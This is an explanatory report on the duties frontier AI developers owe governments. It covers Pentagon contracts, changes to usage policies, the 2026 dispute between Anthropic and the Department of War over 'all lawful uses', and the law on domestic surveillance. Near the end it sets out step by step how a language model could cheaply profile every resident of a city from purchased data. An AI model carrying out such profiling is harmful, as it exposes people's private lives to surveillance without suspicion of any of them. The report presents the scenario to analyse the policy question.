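# Responsibilities of frontier AI developers toward governments, military use and competition

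## Frontier developers, governments and the kinds of obligation between them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of general capability. In the United States the term covers Anthropic, Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. In China it covers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, among others, and in Europe the nearest candidate is the French company Mistral AI. The group has no clear boundary, because the frontier keeps moving and nobody keeps an official list. DefenseScoop (2026), a trade publication on military technology, defines frontier companies only by their models, which are the most advanced, large-scale ones. When the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office hired four of the companies above, it added that frontier firms also "pioneer efforts to address" the benefits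 and risks of the technology (CDAO, 2025).

Frontier AI developers sell to governments, obey their laws and are part of their plans for competing with rival states. What a developer owes a government depends on which of these dealings is involved and on whether the duty comes from a statute, a contract, a public promise or morality. A company can keep all its contracts and still break a public promise, or keep both and still act wrongly.

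### Supplier, regulated firm, national asset

As a supplier, a developer sells the government access to its models. Bowne (2023) points out in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* that commercial firms pay for most AI development and build it for civilian buyers, whereas most military technology grew out of military needs and government money. An AI developer therefore has more bargaining power than a traditional arms maker, because it can do without the contract. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms of all sizes and found that they consider the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its procurement rules. They prefer agreements that both sides negotiate and revise as they go over agreements with fixed requirements. The research ended in early 2023, before the Pentagon began buying large language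 models from today's frontier companies, so it is better evidence about the AI industry in general than about those companies.

As a regulated firm, a developer must follow a government's rules whether or not it does business with that government. An American company that offers a model in Europe falls under European law. Chinese developers must file their public chatbots with the country's internet regulator. US export controls limit which chips and know-how a company may send abroad.

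Governments also see developers as a source of strength against other states, and the companies encourage this view. In a 2025 paper on security, OpenAI listed among its aims an international coalition "to promote U.S.-built democratic AI". In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. Such language makes it harder for a company to justify withholding its models, because officials can reply that it should not withhold something vital to national defence.

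Unlike an ordinary customer, a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can do more than shop elsewhere. When Anthropic and the Department of War (the US Department of Defense's name since September 2025) failed to agree on contract limits in early 2026, the Trump administration designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. A federal judge overturned the designation in August, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

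### Four sources of obligation

A statute binds a developer without its consent. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce large-scale risks from them and report serious incidents. The European Commission enforces these duties and can demand documents and impose fines. But the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not protect the people on whom an army uses such a system.

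A contract binds the developer and the government because both signed it, and as a rule only they can enforce it. The government can withhold payment, end the agreement or sue. The developer can also sue, or cut off access if the terms allow. The main examples are the agreements the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle found in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) that all four contain an "information sharing" provision, which sets up a two-way exchange between company and military.

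Outsiders can hardly check whether either side keeps such terms. Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get more than 400 pages of these contracts, many heavily redacted. One document, a version of OpenAI's agreement from early 2026, contained a promise to give the Pentagon models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that seldom turn down a request. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that the page was a draft and that it rejected the wording; the Pentagon says that the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. They may well be right, but neither gave the reporters the full final text, and the matching passage is blacked out in the contract that OpenAI signed on 27 February. (The Intercept disclosed that it is in a copyright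 suit with OpenAI.) Legislators have learned little more. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the department had announced agreements with eight AI companies for classified systems with "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics".

A usage policy, the developer's list of what customers may not do with its model, also works through the contract and places duties on the customer. The developer enforces these duties by controlling access. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, a suspected violation can lead to a warning, slower service, suspension or termination. Because the duties are the customer's, a developer that waives a rule for a favoured customer breaks no contract, even if the public relied on the rule.

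A published commitment is a promise that a developer makes to the public. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (OpenAI, July 2026) sets out such promises, along with an accompanying statement of principles. In the principles, OpenAI undertakes not to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment and accountability, or uses that evade legal oversight. OpenAI is the chief enforcer of these promises. It expects its decisions on particular deals to build up a kind of case law, but it undertakes to share those precedents only "with the company", so outsiders have to trust that it is consistent. Journalists and employees can point out a breach, and a consumer-protection agency could in principle treat a false public promise as a deceptive business practice. OpenAI can also rewrite its promises. Safety frameworks, in which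 developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what protections they will then apply, began as commitments of this kind.

Moral responsibility covers what a company and the people in it ought to do, regardless of what the law, contracts and past promises require. OpenAI tells customers in its *Usage policies* (2026) that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations". Courts do not enforce purely moral duties, but employees, customers and the public can try to do so by quitting, leaving or protesting, and they sometimes succeed. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against one of the company's military projects, and dozens resigned the following month, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Google then let the contract lapse.

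People who take moral responsibility seriously disagree about what it requires of developers. The Google petitioners thought they ought to keep out of warfare, while Amodei thinks a developer ought to help democracies fight. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that decisions about targeting, and about the limits on a military's use of AI, are "ultimately state obligations" and that corporate power over them is a worrying development. On that view, a company can do wrong by setting limits on military use as well as by failing to set them.

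### From Project Maven to the July 2025 awards

The contract that Google gave up was its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage with AI. Days after confirming that it would not renew, the company published a set of AI principles, in which Google named four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons
- surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms"
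- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google's pledge was narrower than its reputation suggests. It covered weapons and anything else whose main purpose or use is to hurt people or "directly facilitate injury", and it is debatable whether software that identifies objects in drone footage meets that test. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. CBS News noted in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had not specified how the company would be accountable for keeping to the principles.

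OpenAI began with a broader rule. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On that day the company removed the reference to the military but kept a rule against using the service to harm oneself or others, with developing or using weapons as an example. *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (The Intercept, 2024) reported the change, which OpenAI had not announced. A spokesperson first said the revision was meant to make the policy clearer and more readable, then added that the company wanted to pursue national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. In its changelog, OpenAI still describes the revision only as an effort "to be clearer and provide more service-specific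 guidance".

The change mattered because most military work does not involve building a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that changing the ban from "military and warfare" to "weapons" allowed OpenAI to support the systems around a weapon, including command and control. Khlaaf, then at the security firm Trail of Bits, saw a shift from safety to legality, since much military activity is lawful. It is unclear how far the old ban had restrained anyone, because OpenAI had declined the year before to say whether it would enforce it against the Pentagon.

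In November 2024, Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024) that the company was making its Llama models available to US national security agencies and their contractors. This was an exception to Llama's terms, which prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". Meta reportedly extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (AIhub, 2024).

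Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Chinese military researchers had adapted Llama to build a chatbot for uses such as intelligence analysis and command decisions. GZERO Media reported that Meta replied that this broke its terms, said it had taken unspecified action, and called the use of one outdated model irrelevant to the wider competition. The terms formally applied to the researchers, but Meta had almost no way to enforce them because it had released Llama for anyone to download and run on their own machines, leaving it no account to suspend.

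Also in November 2024, Anthropic partnered with Palantir, a software contractor, and Amazon's cloud business to supply its Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies. Claude reached the military's classified systems this way, and in February 2026 it was still the only model there, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defences against drones. The partnership would have been hard to reconcile with the 2023 wording of OpenAI's policy.

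Google was the last to change its policy, replacing its 2018 principles on 4 February 2025 and dropping the list of applications that it would not pursue. It defended the change in a post, *Responsible AI*, which Computer Weekly attributed to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president. The post cited a global competition for AI leadership and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". It also noted that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks since 2018. The competition argument is a reason to help democratic governments in general, but it does not explain why Google could not help them and keep its exclusion of weapons, as it had said in 2018 that it would.

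On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government may spend up to $200 million on each award but does not guarantee that it will. CDAO said the purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a task over many steps, for a variety of missions. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) notes that CDAO did not name the missions. xAI used the occasion to launch a product line called Grok for Government, shortly after its Grok chatbot had produced a series of racist and antisemitic comments.

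The contract papers give more detail. Biddle reported that the companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with applications from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". Those prototypes later became the basis for tools on the Pentagon's classified networks. By the autumn of 2025, four of the five American frontier developers had direct contracts with the US military, and the fifth, Meta, had let the military use its models.

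### What the policies say now

Google has not restored its exclusion of weapons. In *Our AI Principles*, as they stood in December 2025, Google commits to projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, and to human oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Richardson and King wrote in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2026) that Google was applying its principles to its products and research. It is harder to hold Google to the newer text than to its 2018 pledge, because the result of weighing benefits against risks depends on who does the weighing. An employee could have shown that a missile-guidance project broke the 2018 pledge.

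OpenAI has replaced its flat ban of 2023 with a system of permissions. Under its current policy, which took effect on 20 November 2026, customers may not use its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use", and they need the company's review and approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement purpose. OpenAI may also grant chosen partners exceptions case by case, subject to its national security principles. Under those principles, OpenAI does not rule out offensive military operations, and it requires "heightened scrutiny" for targeting but does not ban it outright.

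Anthropic's list of prohibitions is longer and more specific. Under the policy in effect since 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, users may not develop weapons, build software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", or track people without consent, including for "battlefield management". The policy does not exclude any industry as such, so an army can be a customer. Anthropic may also agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. In September 2025, it wrote on its support page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* that it might, for example, allow selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence, while its bans on designing or using weapons and on domestic surveillance stayed in force. The current policy includes the general power to make exceptions but does not list the bans that would still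 apply.

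## The phrase "all lawful uses" in military contracts

An "all lawful uses" clause lets a government use a model for anything the law permits and gives the supplier no further say. The wording varies a little. Pentagon officials write "any lawful use", OpenAI's contract uses "all lawful purposes", and an early draft of a rule for civilian agencies used "any lawful Government purpose".

The alternative to an "all lawful uses" contract keeps the law as the outer limit and adds a list of uses the supplier excludes. The exclusions apply only to that supplier's model, so they don't stop the government from doing the same things by other means. The list changes what the government may do with the model only if it includes lawful uses. But even if every listed use is already illegal, the list affects who decides whether a use is allowed. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) emphasizes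 this difference most. A supplier whose contract bans mass surveillance of Americans can interpret the ban itself and object to a breach. If the contract refers to the law instead, the government's interpretation of the law prevails, at least until a court rules otherwise.

What counts as "lawful" may also change without an act of Congress, because the president can rewrite an executive order and the defence secretary can rewrite a departmental directive. Some of the main rules on autonomous weapons and intelligence work are orders and directives of this kind. *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) notes that the Pentagon wants no usage limits beyond those in statute, so a supplier needs to know whether breaking an order or directive would count as unlawful.

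### The negotiation up to 26 February 2026

The fullest account of the talks is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided Anthropic's lawsuit over the penalties that followed the talks. The order treats most of the facts below as undisputed. The litigation continues, and Anthropic has asked a full appeals court to revisit a 2–1 ruling on its designation as a supply chain risk, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

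Anthropic had already loosened its rules for the military to allow foreign intelligence analysis, and by January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners also allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing them.

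In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving its staff access to AI models. The department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department and its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

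Amodei's case was partly technical. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that "existing law was not written to address", and that a model might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. In an email of 15 January, he said the limits followed from how the models behave and fail, and that he did not wish to second-guess the department on operations. Better models would eventually resolve the concern about reliability, but they would worsen the concern about outdated surveillance law.

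On 9 January, in the middle of this exchange, the Department of War (2026) issued a memorandum on AI strategy signed by Hegseth. In it, he wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He justified the overall strategy by the need for speed, and told officials to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". After that, Michael could hardly grant Anthropic an exception without departing from the secretary's order. The legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* points out that such language also shifts responsibility for managing the risk to the Pentagon.

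The Next Web (2026) reported from the court record that, as the tone of the emails hardened, Michael called the guardrails "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". He also told Amodei that the department saw no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei replied that US law permits domestic surveillance, so a promise to stay within the law would not rule it out. He added that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove" his red lines. On 15 February, still trying to rescue the talks, he wrote that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost" in the exchanges over legal language, according to Internal Tech Emails, in *Anthropic negotiates with the Pentagon*.

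Michael's account of one meeting helps to explain why the Pentagon objected to exclusions. He told the court that on 4 December Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. He had earlier described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Both descriptions could fit the same offer, since somebody has to ask for any exceptions a contract allows. A commander has good reason not to want to call a company during an operation. Anthropic could have let the Pentagon decide when an exception applied, but then the ban would not have restrained the Pentagon.

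Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", said that other vendors had never raised them, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" or face penalties. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The two sides kept exchanging drafts after that. On 4 March Michael wrote "I think we are very close here", so they may have disagreed over only a few phrases.

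### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI reached its own agreement on 27 February and published the main clauses the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It added two sentences to the contract on 2 March after a public backlash. The table compares the published clauses with the rules that already bound the Pentagon.

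| Clause | What it adds to existing rules |
|---|---|
| The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols" | Nothing definite. The protocols could be a limit, but the clause does not name them. |
| The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Nothing. Where no rule requires human control, neither does the clause. |
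| It will not take other high-stakes decisions that need human approval "under the same authorities" | Nothing. |
| AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must pass rigorous testing, under Directive 3000.09 of 25 January 2023 | Nothing at signing. The date may preserve the requirement if the Pentagon changes the directive. |
| Intelligence work with private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two named statutes, Executive Order 12333 and departmental directives | Nothing. |
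| No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities" | Nothing clear. Monitoring under some constraint remains open. |
| No domestic law enforcement except as the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit | Nothing. |
| 2 March: no intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws | Possibly a limit, depending on what the reference to applicable laws does. |
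| 2 March: this covers deliberate tracking with commercially acquired personal data | Probably a real limit, since the law lets agencies buy much of this data. |

Restating a law in a contract has some value because an illegal use then also breaches the contract, and OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement over a breach. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, defended the approach along these lines, writing that the company accepted the department's "all lawful uses" language but made the department spell out in the contract which laws constrained it on surveillance and autonomy. Glover (2026), in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, quotes both her post and critics of the deal. One critic, Sarah Shoker, the former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that words like "unconstrained" fall short of a complete prohibition and leave the company's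 leaders room for manoeuvre.

OpenAI's red line rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, but the weapons clause in its contract prohibits only what some other rule already prohibits. OpenAI relies on its technical safeguards for the rest. It supplies the model only through the cloud, runs its own filters and monitoring, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. Tillipman thinks these safeguards may protect more than the wording does, because they can stop a use before it happens. She also asks whether OpenAI's filters or the "all lawful uses" term would prevail if the filters blocked something lawful, and she reads Hegseth's memorandum as hostile to technical limits as well as contractual ones. Mulligan, by contrast, remembers the Pentagon's position as allowing OpenAI to build its model to refuse whatever it liked, provided it did not try to govern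 operations through a usage policy.

The amendment of 2 March addresses the point Amodei had raised. Glover notes that American agencies are already allowed to buy large amounts of data on citizens, including their locations and phone records. If the amendment stops the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to track Americans with such data, then the department agreed to exclude a lawful use days after refusing two such exclusions from Anthropic. But the first new sentence opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", and if those words are a condition, the amendment still permits any surveillance the law allows. Tillipman finds the text unclear but thinks the rest of the agreement favours this second reading. The explicit mention of purchased data counts against it, since the second new sentence would have little purpose if the Pentagon could still use the models on any data it had lawfully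 bought.

Her objection to the word "intentionally" is harder to answer. An analyst might ask a model to map a foreign network and receive detailed files on Americans as a by-product. The published parts of the contract do not define domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon could say that it did not intend any. Anthropic worried about a similar case, in which a model gathers more about Americans than the user meant it to.

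OpenAI also reported that the department had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the services without a new agreement. No law requires this restriction, and it excludes the agencies with the most obvious interest in surveillance. But OpenAI describes the assurance in its own words, and it does not appear in the contract language that the company published.

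### What Google, xAI and the other vendors accepted

There is much less evidence about the other companies. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, write that the Pentagon's later deals "appear to" give it more control over how it uses the models, and they link to coverage of Google's classified agreement of April 2026. For xAI, the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* mentions plans to put Grok on both classified and unclassified networks but does not discuss terms. Tillipman reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff he assumed xAI would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", but this is a competitor's guess. Hegseth's remark that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns is not much better as evidence, since he made it while pressing Anthropic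 to sign.

The contract papers that Biddle obtained are heavily redacted, and the Pentagon disclosed almost no terms when it announced its eight agreements for classified systems around 1 May 2026. Because of Hegseth's order, these agreements probably contain some form of "any lawful use", but it is unclear whether they also contain additions like OpenAI's. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, but it has not said that the Pentagon did so.

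### Whether procurement rules make the term standard

The term is standard in the Pentagon by order of the secretary. An order is weaker than a regulation or a statute because a later secretary could withdraw it with another memorandum. As of February, the department had not released the standard wording. On 20 October, the Pentagon's contracting office sent out templates for AI purchases, but these implement President Trump's requirements that models be "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the templates in some detail and does not mention a lawful-use clause.

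The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), of 5 June, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which the armed forces depend, though it does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, but they can grant waivers of up to a year. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) interprets this as an order to drop any company that tries to restrict the government's use of its AI. The text is narrower, because it concerns a company's power to block or degrade a system. Anthropic's exclusions were only promises, so they gave it no such power. OpenAI says that it runs and updates the filters on its cloud service, and a filter that refuses military requests looks much more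 like what the memorandum prohibits. Tillipman told Breaking Defense that agencies would have to carry out the policy contract by contract, and that she was waiting to see how it would be worded in a clause.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), a civilian agency that negotiates contracts other agencies use, proposed similar wording in a standard AI clause. The clause would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose", regardless of the supplier's commercial licence terms, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). It would also have barred systems from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. After industry objected, GSA revised the clause in June, dropping the broad licence and limiting the government's use to the purposes and scope of work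 in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

The final clause took effect on 19 October. It overrides any supplier policy or terms of service that conflict with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A supplier therefore cannot rely on its standard usage policy in these contracts. If the final clause keeps the licence from the June draft, the supplier can still exclude a use by leaving it out of the agreed scope of work.

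### When the law is silent, changes or is secret

Suppose an agency legally buys location records, browsing histories and contact lists, and has a model combine them into a profile of each resident of a city. Amodei gave this kind of example in his statement of 26 February, as reported in Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). If no law forbids combining the records, an "all lawful uses" clause permits it. Anthropic's exclusion would have prohibited it. OpenAI's amended contract probably does too, since the agency would be deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. The amendment would not protect against other new capabilities that neither Congress nor OpenAI's lawyers had foreseen.

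The Pentagon says that in such cases elected officials should fill the gaps in the law. Michael has said that the rules and policies of the US military cannot be in the hands of one company. This is persuasive as a view about who should write lasting rules, but less convincing about the period before they are written, because an "all lawful uses" clause lets the agency go ahead before Congress has settled the question.

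OpenAI's contract protects less clearly against later rule changes than the company's public account suggests. OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits on its models. In the published wording, only Directive 3000.09 has a date that could tie the contract to a particular version. The years in the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 are part of their names. The other references are to "applicable" laws and directives, which would normally mean those in force at the time of use.

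The dated reference applies only to the sentence about testing. The ban on directing autonomous weapons depends on "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control for some type of weapon, the ban would no longer cover that type, while the testing requirement would stay as it was in 2023. The unpublished part of the contract may contain a general clause that fixes all the rules as of February 2026. Tillipman notes that outsiders cannot tell how the freeze works without the full text.

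In NSPM-11 the president has already ordered Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that an update was sensible because the technology had changed. Hegseth's January memorandum also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not found in statute, so the Pentagon may be able to set a policy aside without rewriting it. A plain exclusion would survive these changes because it does not refer to the law. Renegotiation could still remove it, as it removed most of Anthropic's restrictions in the autumn of 2025.

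A clause that depends on the law is weakest when the government interprets the law in secret. The government may have a classified legal opinion that a programme is lawful, and the supplier may never learn of it. Dave Kasten, head of policy at the research group Palisade Research, wrote of OpenAI's contract that behind each bad intelligence scandal of the past three decades there was a legal memo that found it consistent with the same authorities. NSPM-11 provides for a classified annex. Tillipman points out that the government is often the only interpreter of the law at the moment of use. Under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees must usually keep working and seek money afterwards. Anthropic's July 2025 award was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of contract outside the main procurement rules that gives the supplier only the dispute procedures it negotiated.

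Listing forbidden uses in the contract removes part of this difficulty. Anthropic could have known what its ban on mass surveillance of Americans meant without seeing a secret memo, but it could not see what the military did with Claude, so it might never have learned of a breach. OpenAI says that its cloud service and cleared staff let it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, it is more likely to notice a forbidden use, but under its contract the Pentagon could answer that the use was lawful for reasons the Pentagon cannot disclose.

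## Mass domestic surveillance as a prohibited use

Mass domestic surveillance is the bulk collection or analysis of information about a country's own people, without suspicion of particular individuals. Anthropic and OpenAI both name it as a red line, but neither Amodei's statement of 26 February nor OpenAI's account of its agreement defines it. A government and a supplier can therefore agree to the ban but disagree about what it covers.

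### "Mass", "domestic" and "surveillance"

"Mass" surveillance can mean watching many people, or watching people without a reason specific to each of them. Suppose an agency tracks the phones of 300 people because they attended a protest. The group is small, but the agency suspects none of them of anything. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a bill to restrict the Pentagon's use of AI. The bill does not use the word "mass". It would prohibit monitoring, tracking or profiling people "without an individualized, articulable legal basis", so it would protect the 300 protesters. OpenAI's amendment of 2 March also omits the word, and on its face protects even a single person.

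"Domestic" can refer to where people are or to their nationality. Anthropic's ban protected Americans, and OpenAI's amendment protects "U.S. persons and nationals". In American intelligence law, US persons are mainly citizens, permanent residents, and American companies and associations. A foreign student in Chicago is not a US person, so OpenAI's wording does not protect her. Slotkin's bill would, because it covers anyone "in the United States". OpenAI's wording would protect an American living in Paris, but the bill would not.

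"Surveillance" is the most ambiguous word in "mass domestic surveillance". In everyday speech, it can include compiling a file on a neighbour from public sources. But American surveillance law mostly regulates how the government obtains information, for example by tapping a line or ordering a company to hand over records. An official can therefore argue that sorting through data the government already holds is not surveillance. Slotkin's bill rules out this argument by including "profiling" and by applying "regardless of the origin of the data used".

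### The law on collecting and buying data

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. The government generally needs a judge's warrant to obtain information in which a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that people usually lose this protection for records they share with a company, such as a bank. It made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) for the location records that phone networks keep. In *Chatrie v. United States* (29 June 2026), the majority extended the protection to the location history that Google stored for its users, even for short periods. Google recorded a phone's position 720 times a day on average.

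The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs electronic surveillance for intelligence purposes inside the United States. Agencies normally need an order from a special court for each target. Under Section 702, added in 2008, the court instead approves the scope of collection once a year. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that agencies can then require American communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad. If one of these foreigners writes to an American, the agency obtains the American's messages too and may search them later without a warrant. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026).

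Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, governs much of the spying abroad that falls outside FISA. No court approves this spying in advance.

None of these rules clearly stops the government from buying data. Phone apps pass their users' location data to commercial brokers, who sell it to advertisers, investigators and government agencies. My Privacy Blog reported that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told the Senate that "we do purchase commercially available information" and that it had produced valuable intelligence. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* both concerned data that the government forced a company to hand over. Courts have not directly decided whether the government needs a warrant to buy location data, according to Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale*.

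Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that the reasoning in *Chatrie* should cover data the government buys, since a person's privacy should not depend on whether the government paid. But they don't expect the courts to settle the matter soon. Agencies buy data secretly, so it is hard to find a purchase to challenge, and the *Chatrie* ruling came seven years after the warrant. ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, argues that the Fourth Amendment does not apply to location data labelled with an advertising ID instead of a phone number, although brokers' customers can often work out whose phone it is.

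### What a language model changes

Imagine a city of a million adults. An agency has bought a month of the residents' phone locations and shopping records and has copied their public posts. It could build a profile of everyone as follows:

1. Ordinary software turns each phone's locations into a list of stops and finds where the phone spends the night. An address directory supplies a likely name.
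2. The software matches shopping records to that name by address, email or phone number.
3. A language model reads public posts and works out which anonymous accounts belong to which resident. One account might mention a late train, a workplace and a child's school that all fit the same phone's stops.
4. The model writes a page on each person, including things that no single record contains. Weekly visits to a clinic, certain purchases and a post about feeling tired may together suggest a diagnosis.
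5. Officials question the collection in plain English, for example by asking who attends a particular mosque and has criticised the police.

David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Hill in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that profiling millions of Americans used to be "computationally impractical" and is now trivial. This is truer of the later steps than of the earlier ones, which agencies could carry out before language models existed. The main obstacle was that people had to read and interpret all the material.

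A rough estimate shows how much cheaper the reading has become. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions that leave out the cost of the data and of checking the results. Developers charge for their models by the token, which is a fragment of a word.

| | Human analysts | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Work per resident | 4 hours | 50,000 tokens read, 2,000 written |
| Assumed price | $75 an hour | $2 per million tokens read, $10 per million written |
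| Cost per resident | $300 | 12 cents |
| Cost for the city | $300 million | $120,000 |
| Time for the city | 2,200 analysts working for a year | 17 hours, with 1,000 copies each taking a minute per resident |

Even if the analysts needed only one hour per person and the model cost ten times as much as estimated, the model would still be about sixty times cheaper than the analysts. An agency that pays analysts has to choose whom to investigate, and usually needs some reason for its choice. At 12 cents a person, it can profile everyone and look for reasons afterwards. If the model assigned the wrong account to 2% of residents, 20,000 people would also have a stranger's opinions in their files.

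### Whether the law already forbids it

Amodei argues that where such surveillance is legal, "this is only because the law has not yet caught up" with AI. His argument depends on the assumption that the law could be lax about scattered records because so few people could use them. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in *United States v. Jones* (2012), writing that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were practical.

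*Chatrie* slightly weakens Amodei's argument, since the Supreme Court is evidently willing to adapt the Fourth Amendment to new technology. But the ruling would not stop the project in the imaginary city. The agency would lose the location data, but it could probably keep the shopping records, which resemble the bank records that the Court distinguished from phone locations. Even if judges extended the ruling to purchases, the agency could certainly keep reading public posts.

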